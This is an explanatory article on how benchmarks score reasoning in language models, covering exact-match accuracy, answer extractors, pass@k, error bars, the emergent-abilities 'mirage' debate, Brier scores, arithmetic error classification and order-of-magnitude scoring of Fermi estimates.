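# Is accuracy enough to measure reasoning in language models? Graded scores, step scores and what they show

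## What accuracy records and what it leaves out

A large language model is a computer program that learns patterns from a very large body of text and writes text in reply to a prompt. Researchers use benchmarks, fixed sets of questions with known answers, to compare these models. Many benchmarks are meant to test reasoning, which means working out an answer over several steps, and they use arithmetic word problems, competition mathematics, logic puzzles or physics questions. The result is usually a single number, accuracy, which is the share of questions whose final answer the marking procedure counts as correct.

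Researchers dispute how much accuracy shows about reasoning. Two models with equal accuracy can differ in how wrong their wrong answers are, how they reach their right answers, and how reliably they reach them. Several groups have therefore proposed finer scores. These scores add information only if they measure something accuracy doesn't already capture, and accuracy captures more than its critics sometimes acknowledge.

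### From a question to a 0 or a 1

GSM8K is a widely used benchmark of grade-school word problems. In a problem of this style, a shop buys 12 boxes of 30 pencils and sells 45 pencils, and the model has to work out how many are left. Each problem comes with a reference answer, here 315. The model writes out its working, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, and gives a result somewhere in it. A small program called an extractor finds the result and standardizes its format, and a marking rule compares it with the reference. Under the most common rule, exact match, an answer scores 1 if it equals the reference and 0 otherwise. Accuracy is the average of these scores.

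The extractor's rules are usually simple. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), the program looks for a number after "The answer is", then for one after an equals sign, then for a last number that follows a concluding phrase. A response that fits no pattern counts as wrong. The researchers checked 200 responses by hand and found the extraction right in 98.5% of them. For short verbal answers, *EffGen* (2026) ignores capitals, punctuation, articles and stray spaces when comparing an answer with the reference. If the two still differ, the program accepts an answer within an edit distance of two, which means that inserting, deleting or replacing at most two characters would turn it into the reference. An answer marked right can therefore differ slightly from the reference.

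These choices can change the score a lot. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) scored the same set of Qwen3-8B responses to the 1,319 GSM8K test questions in three ways. Taking the last number in each response gave 90.37%. Taking the number after a set marker gave 87.87%. A looser search for phrases and equals signs gave 54.59%, because it often picked up numbers from intermediate arithmetic. Every rule can fail on some responses. If a response to the pencil problem ends "so 315 remain, a little over 26 per box", the last-number rule extracts 26 and marks a correct solution wrong. Tight length limits also lower the score. Verma measured 0.08% when the software cut every response off after eight tokens (words or pieces of words) and 93.18% when it allowed 1,024.

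A grader error is a correct answer marked wrong or a wrong answer marked correct. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, one model scores 0.3% under exact match and 80.0% under a rule that compares only the start of the answer. Such errors can still leave comparisons between models largely unchanged. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) reports regrading everything after improving an extractor that had failed on 97.99% of one model's Korean responses. The new rankings correlated with the old at 0.99, where 1 means an identical order.

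### Several attempts at one question

Language models normally choose their words partly at random, so they can answer the same question correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next. Two measures therefore use several attempts at each question. Mean@k is the average accuracy over k attempts, and pass@k is the share of questions that the model solves in at least one of them. *When Agents Fail* (2026) uses both with k = 4, calling them Mean-of-4 and Best-of-4.

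Suppose two models each try three questions four times:

| | Question A | Question B | Question C | mean@4 | pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 4 right | 1 right | 0 right | 42% | 67% |
| Model 2 | 2 right | 2 right | 1 right | 42% | 100% |

Both models answer correctly in five of twelve attempts. Model 2 solves every question at least once but none every time, while Model 1 solves one question every time. Mean accuracy is the relevant figure for a user who receives a single reply. Pass@k is relevant only where a separate check, such as a proof checker or a test suite, can pick out a correct attempt from the k.

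The same data also give pass@k for smaller k. With n attempts at a question, c of them correct, the standard estimate is 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) computes this estimate for each question and then averages the results. For Model 1 on question B, three of the six possible pairs of attempts leave out the single correct attempt, so its pass@2 is one half.

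### How far chance moves the score

A benchmark is a sample of the questions its authors might have asked, and a different sample would have given a somewhat different accuracy. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as random draws from a much larger pool. For marks of 0 and 1, the standard error of an accuracy p on n independent questions is then

√(p(1 − p)/n).

For an accuracy of 37% on 500 questions, the standard error is √(0.37 × 0.63/500), or about 2.2 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from roughly 33% to 41%. Tripling the benchmark to 1,500 questions reduces the standard error to about 1.2 points, which is still slightly more than half its original size.

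Comparing two models is harder still. If both score near 37% on separate sets of 500 questions, the gap between them must be about 6 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Miller recommends giving both models the same questions and analysing the difference on each one. If their scores on individual questions correlate at 0.5, the necessary gap shrinks to a little over 4 points. The necessary gap grows when questions come in groups, such as several about one passage. In one of Miller's examples, the correct standard error was three times the one from a calculation that treats the questions as independent.

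Finer scores are statistically attractive because, among all scores between 0 and 1 with the same average, all-or-nothing scores have the largest variance. Miller gives the example of a multiple-choice test on which the model's chance of answering correctly ranges evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Replacing each 0 or 1 score with the probability the model assigns to the correct option cuts the variance by two thirds, as much as tripling the number of questions would. Averaging four attempts per question cuts it by half.

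Low variance alone doesn't make a score useful, since a score that gave every model 0.5 on every question would have no variance. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) compares the spread of scores across models (signal) with the variation in one model's score between late stages of its training (noise). It also measures how often a ranking of small models predicted the ranking of larger ones trained on the same data. Neither signal nor noise alone tracked that success rate, but their ratio correlated with it at 0.79. Replacing accuracy with a continuous measure based on the probability the model assigns to the correct text often improved the ratio.

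Evidence from stronger systems is more mixed. In *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) rescored published runs of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. On ALE-Bench, a set of 40 optimisation contests, the contest scores separated the top ten models into three statistically distinct groups. All ten tied when the pass mark was set at the median human contestant, and partial credit below that mark left them tied because their differences lay above it. On SWE-fficiency, which measures how much an agent speeds up code, partial credit below the reference helped most in separating the models. On MLE-bench, pass-or-fail scoring already separated the leading models, and the graded score made them harder to tell apart.

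The ALE-Bench remedy doesn't work for most reasoning questions, because a correct answer such as "315 pencils" can't be improved. A graded score can therefore add information only about wrong answers, and a model with 37% accuracy gives many more of those than one with 93%, which gives very few.

### The case for accuracy

A short program can mark thousands of answers for accuracy at almost no cost. Accuracy is also objective in that anyone who applies the same rule to the same text gets the same mark. A confident tone or attractive layout cannot make a wrong answer count as right, but it can sway a language model acting as grader. Dong and colleagues cite work in which a single token fools such a grader. Formatting can still lose a model marks that it deserves, as the extraction results show, and the answer key or tests can be wrong. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs,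 stricter tests reject 17.7% of the median agent's passing solutions. Accuracy also records what users mostly want, as with the shopkeeper, who needs the number of pencils and uses the working only to get it.

A less obvious defence of accuracy is that a crude score may be good enough if the aim is to rank models. In the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt argues that model rankings "replicate to a surprising degree" while absolute scores do not, even between similar datasets. He regards rankings as the main scientific product of benchmarks. His evidence comes from image recognition, where models that do better on ImageNet, the field's standard test, also do better on many other datasets. The order held even when researchers retrained the main model designs on ImageNot, a noisy collection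 that matches ImageNet only in size. In *Compass and certificate*, Koyejo cites a related experiment in which researchers built a new ImageNet test. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, but the order of the models hardly changed.

Hardt does not extend this confidence to language models without conditions. Their developers train them on different and often undisclosed text, so a weaker model may outscore a stronger one because its training prepared it better for a given test. Rankings that pool many tasks are also fragile, and adding weak models can change the order of the leaders. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2025) compared rankings of 61 models of up to 14 billion parameters on 24 benchmarks, most of them multiple choice. Agreement between pairs of benchmarks averaged 0.52 on Kendall's tau, meaning that two benchmarks ranked roughly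 three pairs of models in four in the same order. After the researchers trained every model on practice material for each test, the figure rose to 0.76, or nearly nine pairs in ten. Rankings by accuracy can therefore be robust, but the published ones for language models reflect both ability and preparation.

### What the mark discards

The pencil problem shows what accuracy leaves out. An answer of 316, an answer of 3,150 and a blank response all score 0, though only the first is close to the correct answer of 315. A response that works out 12 × 30 as 350 and then 350 − 45 as 315 scores 1 because its two mistakes cancel; researchers call such a solution a false positive. Accuracy on a single run also cannot distinguish a model with a 50% chance of solving each question from one that always solves the same half and never the rest, because both have an expected score of 50%.

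How serious these losses are depends on what "reasoning quality" means, and writers use the phrase in at least three senses. Some mean correct results, which accuracy measures directly, apart from grader error. Others mean valid steps, each following from the problem and the steps before it. Still others mean a general ability that produces both and would carry over to unfamiliar problems. Psychologists and linguists call such an ability competence, as distinct from performance. Good evidence for one sense can be poor evidence for another. For example, Zhang and colleagues found that, after equal preparation, one underlying factor accounted for 86% of the variance in scores across their models. This suggests that the scores reflect something general, but the factor also rises with the computing power used in training, and the analysis does not show that it is reasoning rather than, say, breadth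 of knowledge.

This is a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for traits such as personality, which no one can observe directly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applied it to language models in a review of 445 benchmarks from leading conferences, in which 29 experts coded the papers. Exact match was the most common metric, which 81.3% of the benchmarks used at least in part and 40.7% used alone. For scores with partial credit, the figures were 20.9% and 0.9%. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Just over half, 53.4%, offered any evidence of construct validity.

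The review covers papers up to 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. The coding also required judgement, and agreement between two reviewers of the same paper was moderate. Still, the gap between how often authors use exact match and how often they defend their choice of measure is too wide for coding differences to explain. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K generally valid for grade-school mathematics but are doubtful when readers treat its scores as evidence of "logical reasoning". They add that for many abilities the process matters as much as the answer.

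There are three kinds of proposed finer measurement. Graded scores give a wrong answer more credit the closer it is to the reference answer. Step scores assess the intermediate steps of a solution. Stability scores record whether a model gives the same answer to a repeated or reworded question. All three capture information that accuracy leaves out, but a more detailed score can still measure the wrong thing, so each needs its own evidence of construct validity.

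## Arithmetic: counting wrong digits

A wrong sum is easy to grade by counting its wrong digits. In 2023, three Stanford researchers used such a count to challenge the widely discussed claim that some abilities appear suddenly once a large language model reaches a certain size.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) had made the claim a year earlier. It called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. Arithmetic was one of its main examples. On a set of short addition, subtraction and multiplication problems, the scores of OpenAI's GPT-3 models stayed close to zero up to about 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training), then rose sharply. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025), a survey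 of the dispute, gives these accuracies for three-digit addition alone: 1% at 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. The pattern worried safety researchers because a dangerous ability might appear with as little warning.

### How exact match can produce a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) proposed in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the models improve steadily and that the marking rule makes this look like a jump. According to Quanta Magazine (2024), Koyejo credits the idea to Schaeffer, who noticed that a model's performance seemed to change with how researchers measured it.

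Suppose an answer consists of L tokens, one for each digit, and a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others. Exact match requires all L tokens to be right, which happens with probability p × p × … × p, or p^L. Each token is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected number of wrong tokens is L(1 − p). For a five-digit answer the two scores behave as follows:

| Chance that a digit is right (p) | Exact match (p^5) | Expected wrong digits, 5(1 − p) |
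|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.03 | 2.5 |
| 0.70 | 0.17 | 1.5 |
| 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

For five-digit answers, raising per-digit accuracy from 0.50 to 0.70 removes one wrong digit on average, and so does raising it from 0.70 to 0.90. If digit errors are independent, exact match rises by 14 percentage points in the first case and by 42 in the second.

Schaeffer and colleagues assume that p grows gradually with model size, because a model's average error in predicting the next token usually falls smoothly as models grow. Under this assumption, if the number of parameters is plotted on a logarithmic scale, exact match on long answers stays near zero before rising sharply, while the number of wrong tokens declines smoothly. A small benchmark exaggerates the effect, because a model with a true accuracy of 0.1% will probably score zero on 100 questions and appear unable to do the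 task.

The independence assumption is false, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge. If it held, both scores would depend only on p for answers of a given length, so they would always rank two models in the same order. They can disagree only when errors cluster, and accuracy can then distinguish two models that have the same graded score. For example, a model that gets 90% of its five-digit answers entirely right and every digit wrong in the remaining 10% averages 0.5 wrong digits per answer, the same as the model in the table with p = 0.90. But its exact-match accuracy is 90% instead of 59%.

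### The GPT-3 results

Schaeffer and colleagues used token edit distance, which counts the edits between the model's output and the reference answer in tokens instead of characters. They tested four models of the GPT-3 family, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. Under exact match, performance on answers of four or five digits jumped as model size increased. When they rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, performance improved steadily with size. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest models scored above chance on exact match. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as the answers got longer, as p^L predicts.

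Schaeffer and colleagues then turned to BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks that had supplied many of the reported cases of emergence. More than 92% of the cases in a hand-labelled list appeared under one of two scores, exact match or the multiple-choice grade, which is 1 if the model gives the correct option its highest probability and 0 otherwise. They also produced a jump deliberately. They took image-recognition networks whose accuracy rose smoothly with size, gave credit only when a network classified every image in a set correctly, and got a curve much like the published ones.

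In the paper, they conclude that some claimed emergent abilities appear to be mirages, but that language models may still have real ones. Schaeffer was blunter in a Stanford HAI news article, *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage*, where he said that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric".

The evidence for smoothness is fairly thin, because each curve has only four points, one per model, and the largest model has 26 times as many parameters as the next largest. Berti and colleagues point out irregularities in the edit-distance curves. They also object that the graphs with extra test questions use a logarithmic vertical axis, which makes a rise from below 10% to nearly 100% look modest. This is a fair objection to the word "mirage", because a model with 80% exact match is far more useful to anyone who needs a correct sum than one with 8%, however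 gradually the individual digits improved. The objection is weaker against the claim that the rise was predictable, which depends on whether accuracy follows p^L and not on how large the rise looks.

### Close in digits, close in value

Berti and colleagues doubt that token edit distance measures skill at arithmetic. They give the sum 4,237 + 5,487 = 9,724. A model that answers 2,724 has only one digit wrong but misses by 7,000. An answer can also be close in value but many edits away. If the reference answer is 10,000, an answer of 9,999 misses by 1 but shares no digit with it and is five edits away.

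| Reference answer | Model's answer | Numerical error | Digit edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,724 | 2,724 | 7,000 | 1 |
| 9,724 | 9,725 | 1 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 9,999 | 1 | 5 |

The numerical error is not necessarily the better measure. In school addition, a person works column by column from the right and carries a 1 whenever a column reaches ten. Forgetting the first carry in 4,237 + 5,487 gives 9,714, and forgetting the second gives 9,624. The mistake is the same, but the numerical error is 10 in the first case and 100 in the second. Each counts as one digit edit, which seems right. But digit edits fail on 4,513 + 5,487 = 10,000, where forgetting the first carry gives 9,990. That single mistake counts as four edits, because the missing carry would have passed through every later column.

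Closeness therefore depends on how one writes the answer. The numbers 15 and 16 differ by one digit in decimal, but in binary they are 1111 and 10000, which are four edits apart. A tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) may also store several digits as one token. If it stored each four-digit number as a single token, then 2,724, 9,725 and 1,111 would all be one token edit away from 9,724, even though 1,111 has every digit wrong. Closeness between formulas likewise depends on whether one compares them as strings or as trees of operations. For rough estimates, the order of magnitude may matter more than any digit.

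The example of 2,724 undermines the inference that a lower edit distance means better reasoning, but it doesn't affect Schaeffer and colleagues' argument about jumps. That argument needed only a reasonable score under which the same outputs improved smoothly, whether or not the score measured understanding.

Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested token edit distance on a BIG-Bench word-unscrambling task, with questions grouped as easy, medium or hard. For all but the smallest models, edit distance was close to equal across the three groups, and it was sometimes better on the hard questions than on the easy ones. It also tracked exact match only weakly, improving at first and then levelling off. This is one task, and it involves words instead of sums, but a score that is about the same on easy and hard questions is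 a poor candidate for a measure of ability.

### Jumps that survive a smoother score

If the marking rule caused every jump, a score with partial credit should remove them all. Wei and colleagues considered this explanation in 2022 and called it "at best an incomplete explanation", because they also saw jumps on classification tasks, where the answer isn't a long string. They conceded that the probability the models gave to the correct text improved smoothly while accuracy stayed flat. According to Berti and colleagues, their tests with partial-credit scores still showed sharp jumps on four tasks: arithmetic, questions about chemical elements, French–English translation and converting phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling.

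The translation result, at least, is weaker than it looks. Researchers measured it with BLEU, a score that counts the word sequences a translation shares with reference translations. Schaeffer and colleagues show that BLEU is itself a sharp score, even though it gives partial credit. It multiplies the match rates for sequences of different lengths, so a translation with no matching four-word sequence gets zero no matter how many single words it gets right.

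For multiple-choice questions the usual smooth alternative is the Brier score, which Schaeffer and colleagues applied to Google's LaMDA models. The jumps they had found under the multiple-choice grade disappeared. The Brier score takes the probability that the model assigns to each option, subtracts it from 1 for the correct option and from 0 for every other, squares the differences and adds them up. Lower is better. A model that puts everything on the correct option scores 0, and one that puts everything on a wrong option scores 2. A model that gives each of four options a probability of 0.25 scores

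(1 − 0.25)² + 3 × (0 − 0.25)² = 0.5625 + 0.1875 = 0.75.

That figure is the baseline for a model that knows none of the answers. Suppose a model ignores the question and always gives option A a probability of 0.7 and the others 0.1 each. If the correct answers are spread evenly over the four options, it scores 0.12 on a quarter of the questions and 1.32 on the rest, or 1.02 on average. If it learned only to give all four options equal probability, its score would improve smoothly from 1.02 to 0.75, though it still wouldn't know any of the answers.

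Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) observed something similar in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested them repeatedly during training. They plotted performance against pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token of its training text, instead of model size. On MMLU and C-Eval, two sets of four-option exam questions, accuracy and the probability of the correct option both stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then climbed. The Brier score began to improve earlier, but until the loss reached that threshold it was no better than 0.75, the score for giving all four options equal probability. The same explanation could apply to some of the smooth LaMDA curves, but confirming it would require comparing them with the right baseline.

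Du and colleagues found a threshold but not quite a leap, since performance rose gradually once the loss fell below 2.2. That value applies only to their training text and tokenizer. Still, their result is good evidence that a continuous score can stay flat and then rise.

Wu and Lo offer a reason for the flat stretch. They tested 56 models with a version of the Brier score that uses only the share of probability on the correct option. As model size increased, performance on easy questions rose, fell, and rose again, while performance on hard questions fell and then rose. The opposing trends roughly cancelled out, so the average hardly moved until both turned upwards. One hard MMLU question asks where heat "doesn't flow". Small models gave an average probability of 0.18 to the correct option and 0.29 to an option that would be correct without the negation. When Wu and Lo repeated the analysis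 with accuracy, scores on the hardest questions stayed near zero, and the later recovery that the continuous score had shown was no longer clear.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) gives a different account. Most studies train one model of each size, but Zhao and colleagues trained small models from hundreds of random starting points. The models trained on additions of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40 digits. At many sizes they fell into two clusters, one that failed almost completely and one that did well. The share of successful models grew gradually with size. A curve drawn from a single model of each size could therefore look smooth or show a sudden jump, depending on which cluster each model fell into.

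The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous score, the model's loss on the worst-predicted token of each answer. A defender of the mirage argument could object that one bad digit still decides this score, much as in exact match. But they also found two clusters under ordinary loss on MMLU, using a half-billion-parameter model whose last layer they had reset 80 times and retrained on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. A statistical test rejected a single cluster (p < 0.001). The lower cluster had an accuracy near 0%, well below the 25% expected from guessing, because those models hadn't learned to answer in the multiple-choice format. So at least one jump that wasn't created by the metric had to do with format and perhaps little to do with reasoning.

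The later evidence on jumps is mixed. Berti and colleagues report that Sun and Wang analysed several thousand published models and found no classic sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks, including GSM8K. The mirage argument seems right that exact match can make gradual progress look like a jump, but wrong if it means that every jump comes from the score.

### Continuous scores as forecasts of accuracy

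Developers now use continuous scores mainly to predict accuracy. Small or half-trained models all score near zero on hard benchmarks, which makes accuracy useless for comparing them. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) tests a model on a solution written by an expert, who may be a person or a stronger model, without having it write anything. At each token, the method records how the model's predictions compare with the expert's actual next token, such as whether that token was among the model's five most likely. Combining ten such statistics with eight ways of weighting the tokens gives 80 scores.

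Patel and colleagues tried the scores on three decisions:

- **Choosing a model.** They ranked 18 models on reasoning benchmarks that they had held back. A combination of the scores correlated with the ranking by accuracy at 0.81. Loss on general web text managed 0.36.
- **Choosing training data.** Using very small models, they predicted which of two training collections would produce the better billion-parameter model, and were right more than 85% of the time across 25 collections. Comparing the small models' benchmark accuracy took roughly 10,000 times as much computing power to do as well.
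- **Predicting the end of a training run.** From early versions of one model they predicted its final accuracy on ten benchmarks, after about 18 times as much training. The typical error was 2.4 percentage points, against 5.9 for predictions from loss and 5.5 for predictions from computing power.

The forecasts from training runs all come from one 7-billion-parameter model, and on five of the ten benchmarks a simpler predictor did better. No single score worked best everywhere, and on the held-back benchmarks the best single score reached only 0.54. To find a good combination of scores, Patel and colleagues needed the accuracy of some models on other benchmarks. The continuous scores are judged here by how well they predict accuracy, so their success can't show that they measure reasoning better than accuracy does.

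### Asking what kind of error occurred

A grader can identify what went wrong in an answer instead of measuring how far it lies from the right one. Shrestha, Kim and Ross (2025), in *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, built GSM-Ranges to do this. They took 100 GSM8K problems, all with one- or two-digit numbers and whole-number answers, and replaced the numbers at six levels. Level 1 keeps the number of digits the same, level 2 uses numbers from 100 to 1,000, and so on up to level 6, which uses numbers from one million to ten million. Where a problem involves multiplication, they enlarged only one of the numbers being multiplied, to keep the calculations manageable. Fifty variants of each problem gave 5,000 questions per level. The wording and the necessary steps stay the same, so in principle every level demands the same reasoning.

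If a response's final answer differs from the reference, OpenAI's GPT-4o translates the response into a short Python program that follows the same steps, mistakes included, but leaves the calculations to the computer. If the program's result matches the reference, the response contained only a non-logical error, such as a slip in arithmetic or a miscopied number. Otherwise, the error counts as logical. In the pencil problem, a model might write that 12 × 30 = 350 and 350 − 45 = 305. The program computes 12 × 30 − 45 and gets the correct answer, 315, so the error was in arithmetic. If the model had instead added the 45 pencils sold, the program would add them too and get 405, so the error would count as logical.

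GPT-4o receives only a list of the numbers in the question, because it tended to repair faulty reasoning when it had the whole text. Shrestha and colleagues checked 200 classifications by hand and agreed with 197 (98.5%).

The table gives results for five of the nine main models as percentages of responses. The share of correct answers is calculated from the two error rates.

| Model | Correct, level 1 → 6 | Logical errors, level 1 → 6 | Non-logical errors, level 1 → 6 |
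|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 72.1 → 24.3 | 24.3 → 38.5 | 3.6 → 37.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 83.6 → 11.8 | 14.5 → 19.4 | 1.9 → 68.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 86.0 → 44.1 | 13.5 → 17.3 | 0.5 → 38.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 94.6 → 73.7 | 5.0 → 9.9 | 0.4 → 16.4 |
| GPT-4o | 94.8 → 89.5 | 5.1 → 5.3 | 0.1 → 5.2 |

Most of the lost accuracy comes from arithmetic, as one would expect with seven-digit numbers. At level 6, Gemma answers twice as many questions correctly as Llama but also makes twice as many logical errors. For someone who plans to give the model a calculator, the logical error rate is the relevant measure.

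More surprisingly, logical errors also increased with the size of the numbers in every main model except GPT-4o, by as much as 14 points. Shrestha and colleagues suspect that the models had seen few large numbers in training. The models could still produce a correct method for large numbers, but they did so less reliably. When the researchers sampled 48 responses to each question from four of the models, at least one response used correct logic on 94% or 95% of the level 6 questions, within two points of the figure for level 1.

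Shrestha and colleagues also took calculations that the models had got wrong inside word problems and posed them on their own. The models did much better, which the researchers read as a sign that the surrounding story disrupts arithmetic. Part of the improvement may come from retesting only failures, since some of them should come out right the second time anyway.

The method has limits. All the questions derive from 100 originals, and the confidence intervals account for variation in the numbers but not in the choice of problems. The classification's 1.5% error rate is small compared with a 14-point rise, but larger than the whole change in GPT-4o's logical errors. Stronger models also make fewer errors to classify. OpenAI's o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering, made four to six logical errors per 100 questions at every level and at most two non-logical ones. The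 translation step applies only to wrong answers, so a response to the pencil problem whose two mistakes cancel out to give 315 still counts as correct.

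## Estimates and facts: the size and seriousness of an error

Sums have exact answers, so exact match is at least a sensible way to mark them. It makes little sense for a question such as how many litres of water a school uses in a week, where any figure depends on guesses about the school's size and its pupils' habits. Such questions are called Fermi problems, after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who was famous for estimating quantities from very little data.

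The usual method is to break the quantity into factors one can guess, then multiply them. *How Much Coffee Was Consumed During EMNLP 2019?* (Kalyan, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) presents 928 such problems, collected from websites, quizzes and olympiads. Its solution for the school is 7 days × 18 litres per pupil × 516 pupils = 65,016 litres. Someone who assumed 20 litres and 500 pupils would get 70,000, which is just as good an estimate, but exact-match scoring would mark it wrong.

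### Scoring by orders of magnitude

In Science Olympiad contests, entrants get full marks for the right order of magnitude (power of ten) and lose a third of the marks for each power of ten by which they miss. Kalyan and colleagues turned this into a continuous graded score. If A is the reference answer and A′ the model's answer, the score is

max(0, 1 − |log₁₀(A′/A)|/3).

For a true value of 1,000 it works out as follows:

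| Answer | Ratio to true value | Powers of ten off | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5,000 | 5 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 3 | 0 |

An answer five times too high gets the same score as one five times too low. As with sums, closeness depends on how one represents a number, but for a rough estimate the ratio is the natural choice.

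Like the Brier score, this score needs a baseline. Answering 1,000 to every question earns an average of 0.22, and the language models that Kalyan and colleagues trained for the task in 2021 did no better when they answered directly. Liu, Rabat Villarreal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM for Complex Reasoning Task*, later measured averages of 0.40 to 0.50 for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 on the same questions. A single answer that scores 0.5 is off by a factor of about 32 in either direction.

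### Errors that cancel

Suppose a model assumes that the school has 5,160 pupils, ten times too many, and that each uses 1.8 litres a day, ten times too little. The product is still 65,016 and the score is a perfect 1.

Some cancellation of errors is a normal part of the method. If someone guesses four factors, and each guess is equally likely to be three times too high or three times too low, the errors cancel completely in three cases out of eight. The answer is off by a factor of 9 in half the cases and by a factor of 81 in one case out of eight. An estimate can therefore be more accurate than the guesses behind it even if the solver did nothing wrong. It is a more serious problem when an answer gets a good score using factors that have nothing to do with the question.

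In a real example from Kalyan and colleagues, the question was how many people are in the air over Europe at any moment. The reference solution multiplies 1.27 million people airborne worldwide by Europe's share of the Earth, 6.7%, to get 85,090. The model multiplied 10,000 airborne people by "around 10 stations in Europe" to get 100,000, and scored 0.98. On another question, the model sensibly divided the volume of a bucket by the volume of a jelly bean, but it guessed both volumes badly and scored almost zero.

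The dataset did include a way to score the working. The model could write its estimate as a small program that lists the sub-questions, a value for each, the fact behind each value, and the operations that combine them. Kalyan and colleagues checked whether the program ran and how close its result was to the reference answer. When they supplied facts with the question, they also checked whether the program used the right ones. With only the relevant facts supplied, their best model scored 0.98 out of 1 for choosing facts, but its programs' results scored only 0.36 on average. So the model's difficulty was mostly in combining the facts, which a score for the final number alone could not have shown.

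They dropped the check on facts when none were supplied, because a question can have many reasonable decompositions and the dataset holds only one. At least three quarters of the programs ran, but their results scored no more than 0.04 on average. The program about Europe passes both remaining checks because it runs and its result is close, but neither check tests whether the decomposition makes sense.

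### Large errors that models share

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) on 529 of these questions. The models had 3 to 72 billion parameters, and most of them answered each question about 350 times. The error is log₁₀ of the model's answer minus log₁₀ of the reference answer, so an error of +2 means the answer was 100 times too high.

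The errors are heavy-tailed, with a few enormous ones. Ignoring sign, the median error was 1.86 powers of ten, or about 70 times too high or too low. The mean was 3.65 and the largest error was 142. That one answer adds as much to the total as 76 median errors, so Fortuna and Bertalanič capped every error at 5 powers of ten before averaging. The best model then averaged 1.69 and the worst 2.87. The 2021 score has a similar cap at three powers of ten. A cap keeps extreme answers from dominating the average, but it treats all errors beyond it as equally wrong, and where to set it is a matter of judgement. A simpler summary needs no cap. Depending on the model, 12% to 34% of answers came within a factor of about three of the reference, and 30% to 63% missed by a factor of more than 100.

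When a model got a question wrong, it usually made much the same error on every attempt. In the typical model, differences between questions accounted for about 91% of the variance in error, and differences between attempts at the same question accounted for the rest. Combining thirty answers therefore reduced the error by a median of only 1.7%. If the errors on each question had been independent and equally likely to fall above or below the true value, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%.

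Different models also made similar errors. All 15 overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, typically switching from one to the other near two million. Even after Fortuna and Bertalanič removed this tendency, the errors of two models on the same questions correlated at 0.60 to 0.69.

Models may share errors because they learned from similar text, but badly posed questions and wrong reference answers would have the same effect. Fortuna and Bertalanič flagged 29 questions, 5.5% of the total, on which the models largely agreed with one another and disagreed with the answer key. Four of these had answers that could be checked independently, and the models were right on all four. Most of the others were ill-posed. Removing all 29 lowered the median error only from 1.86 to 1.78, so errors in the key explain little of the overall pattern. A large deviation on a single question,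 though, may come from an error in the key.

The standard prompts asked for the final number first and the explanation afterwards. In a variant, teams drawn from five models listed their factors and a calculator multiplied them. The teams' average error grew by 0.54 powers of ten, and the share of answers off by more than a factor of 100 rose from 51.5% to 66.9%. The calculator should have helped if arithmetic was the weak point, as it was in most of the GSM-Ranges errors. The models' direct guesses were better than the products of the factors they listed, so a fairly close guess was poor evidence that a model could derive the answer. These results are for small models answering quickly, with extended reasoning switched off, and they may not hold for the leading commercial systems.

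### Ranges instead of single numbers

The estimate "about 65,000 litres, but it could be anywhere from 20,000 to 200,000" gives more information than the first number alone. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) test whether models can supply such ranges. Their benchmark, FermiEval, uses 500 Science Olympiad questions whose answers are powers of ten. For example, if the question is how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania, the answer is 13, meaning 10¹³.

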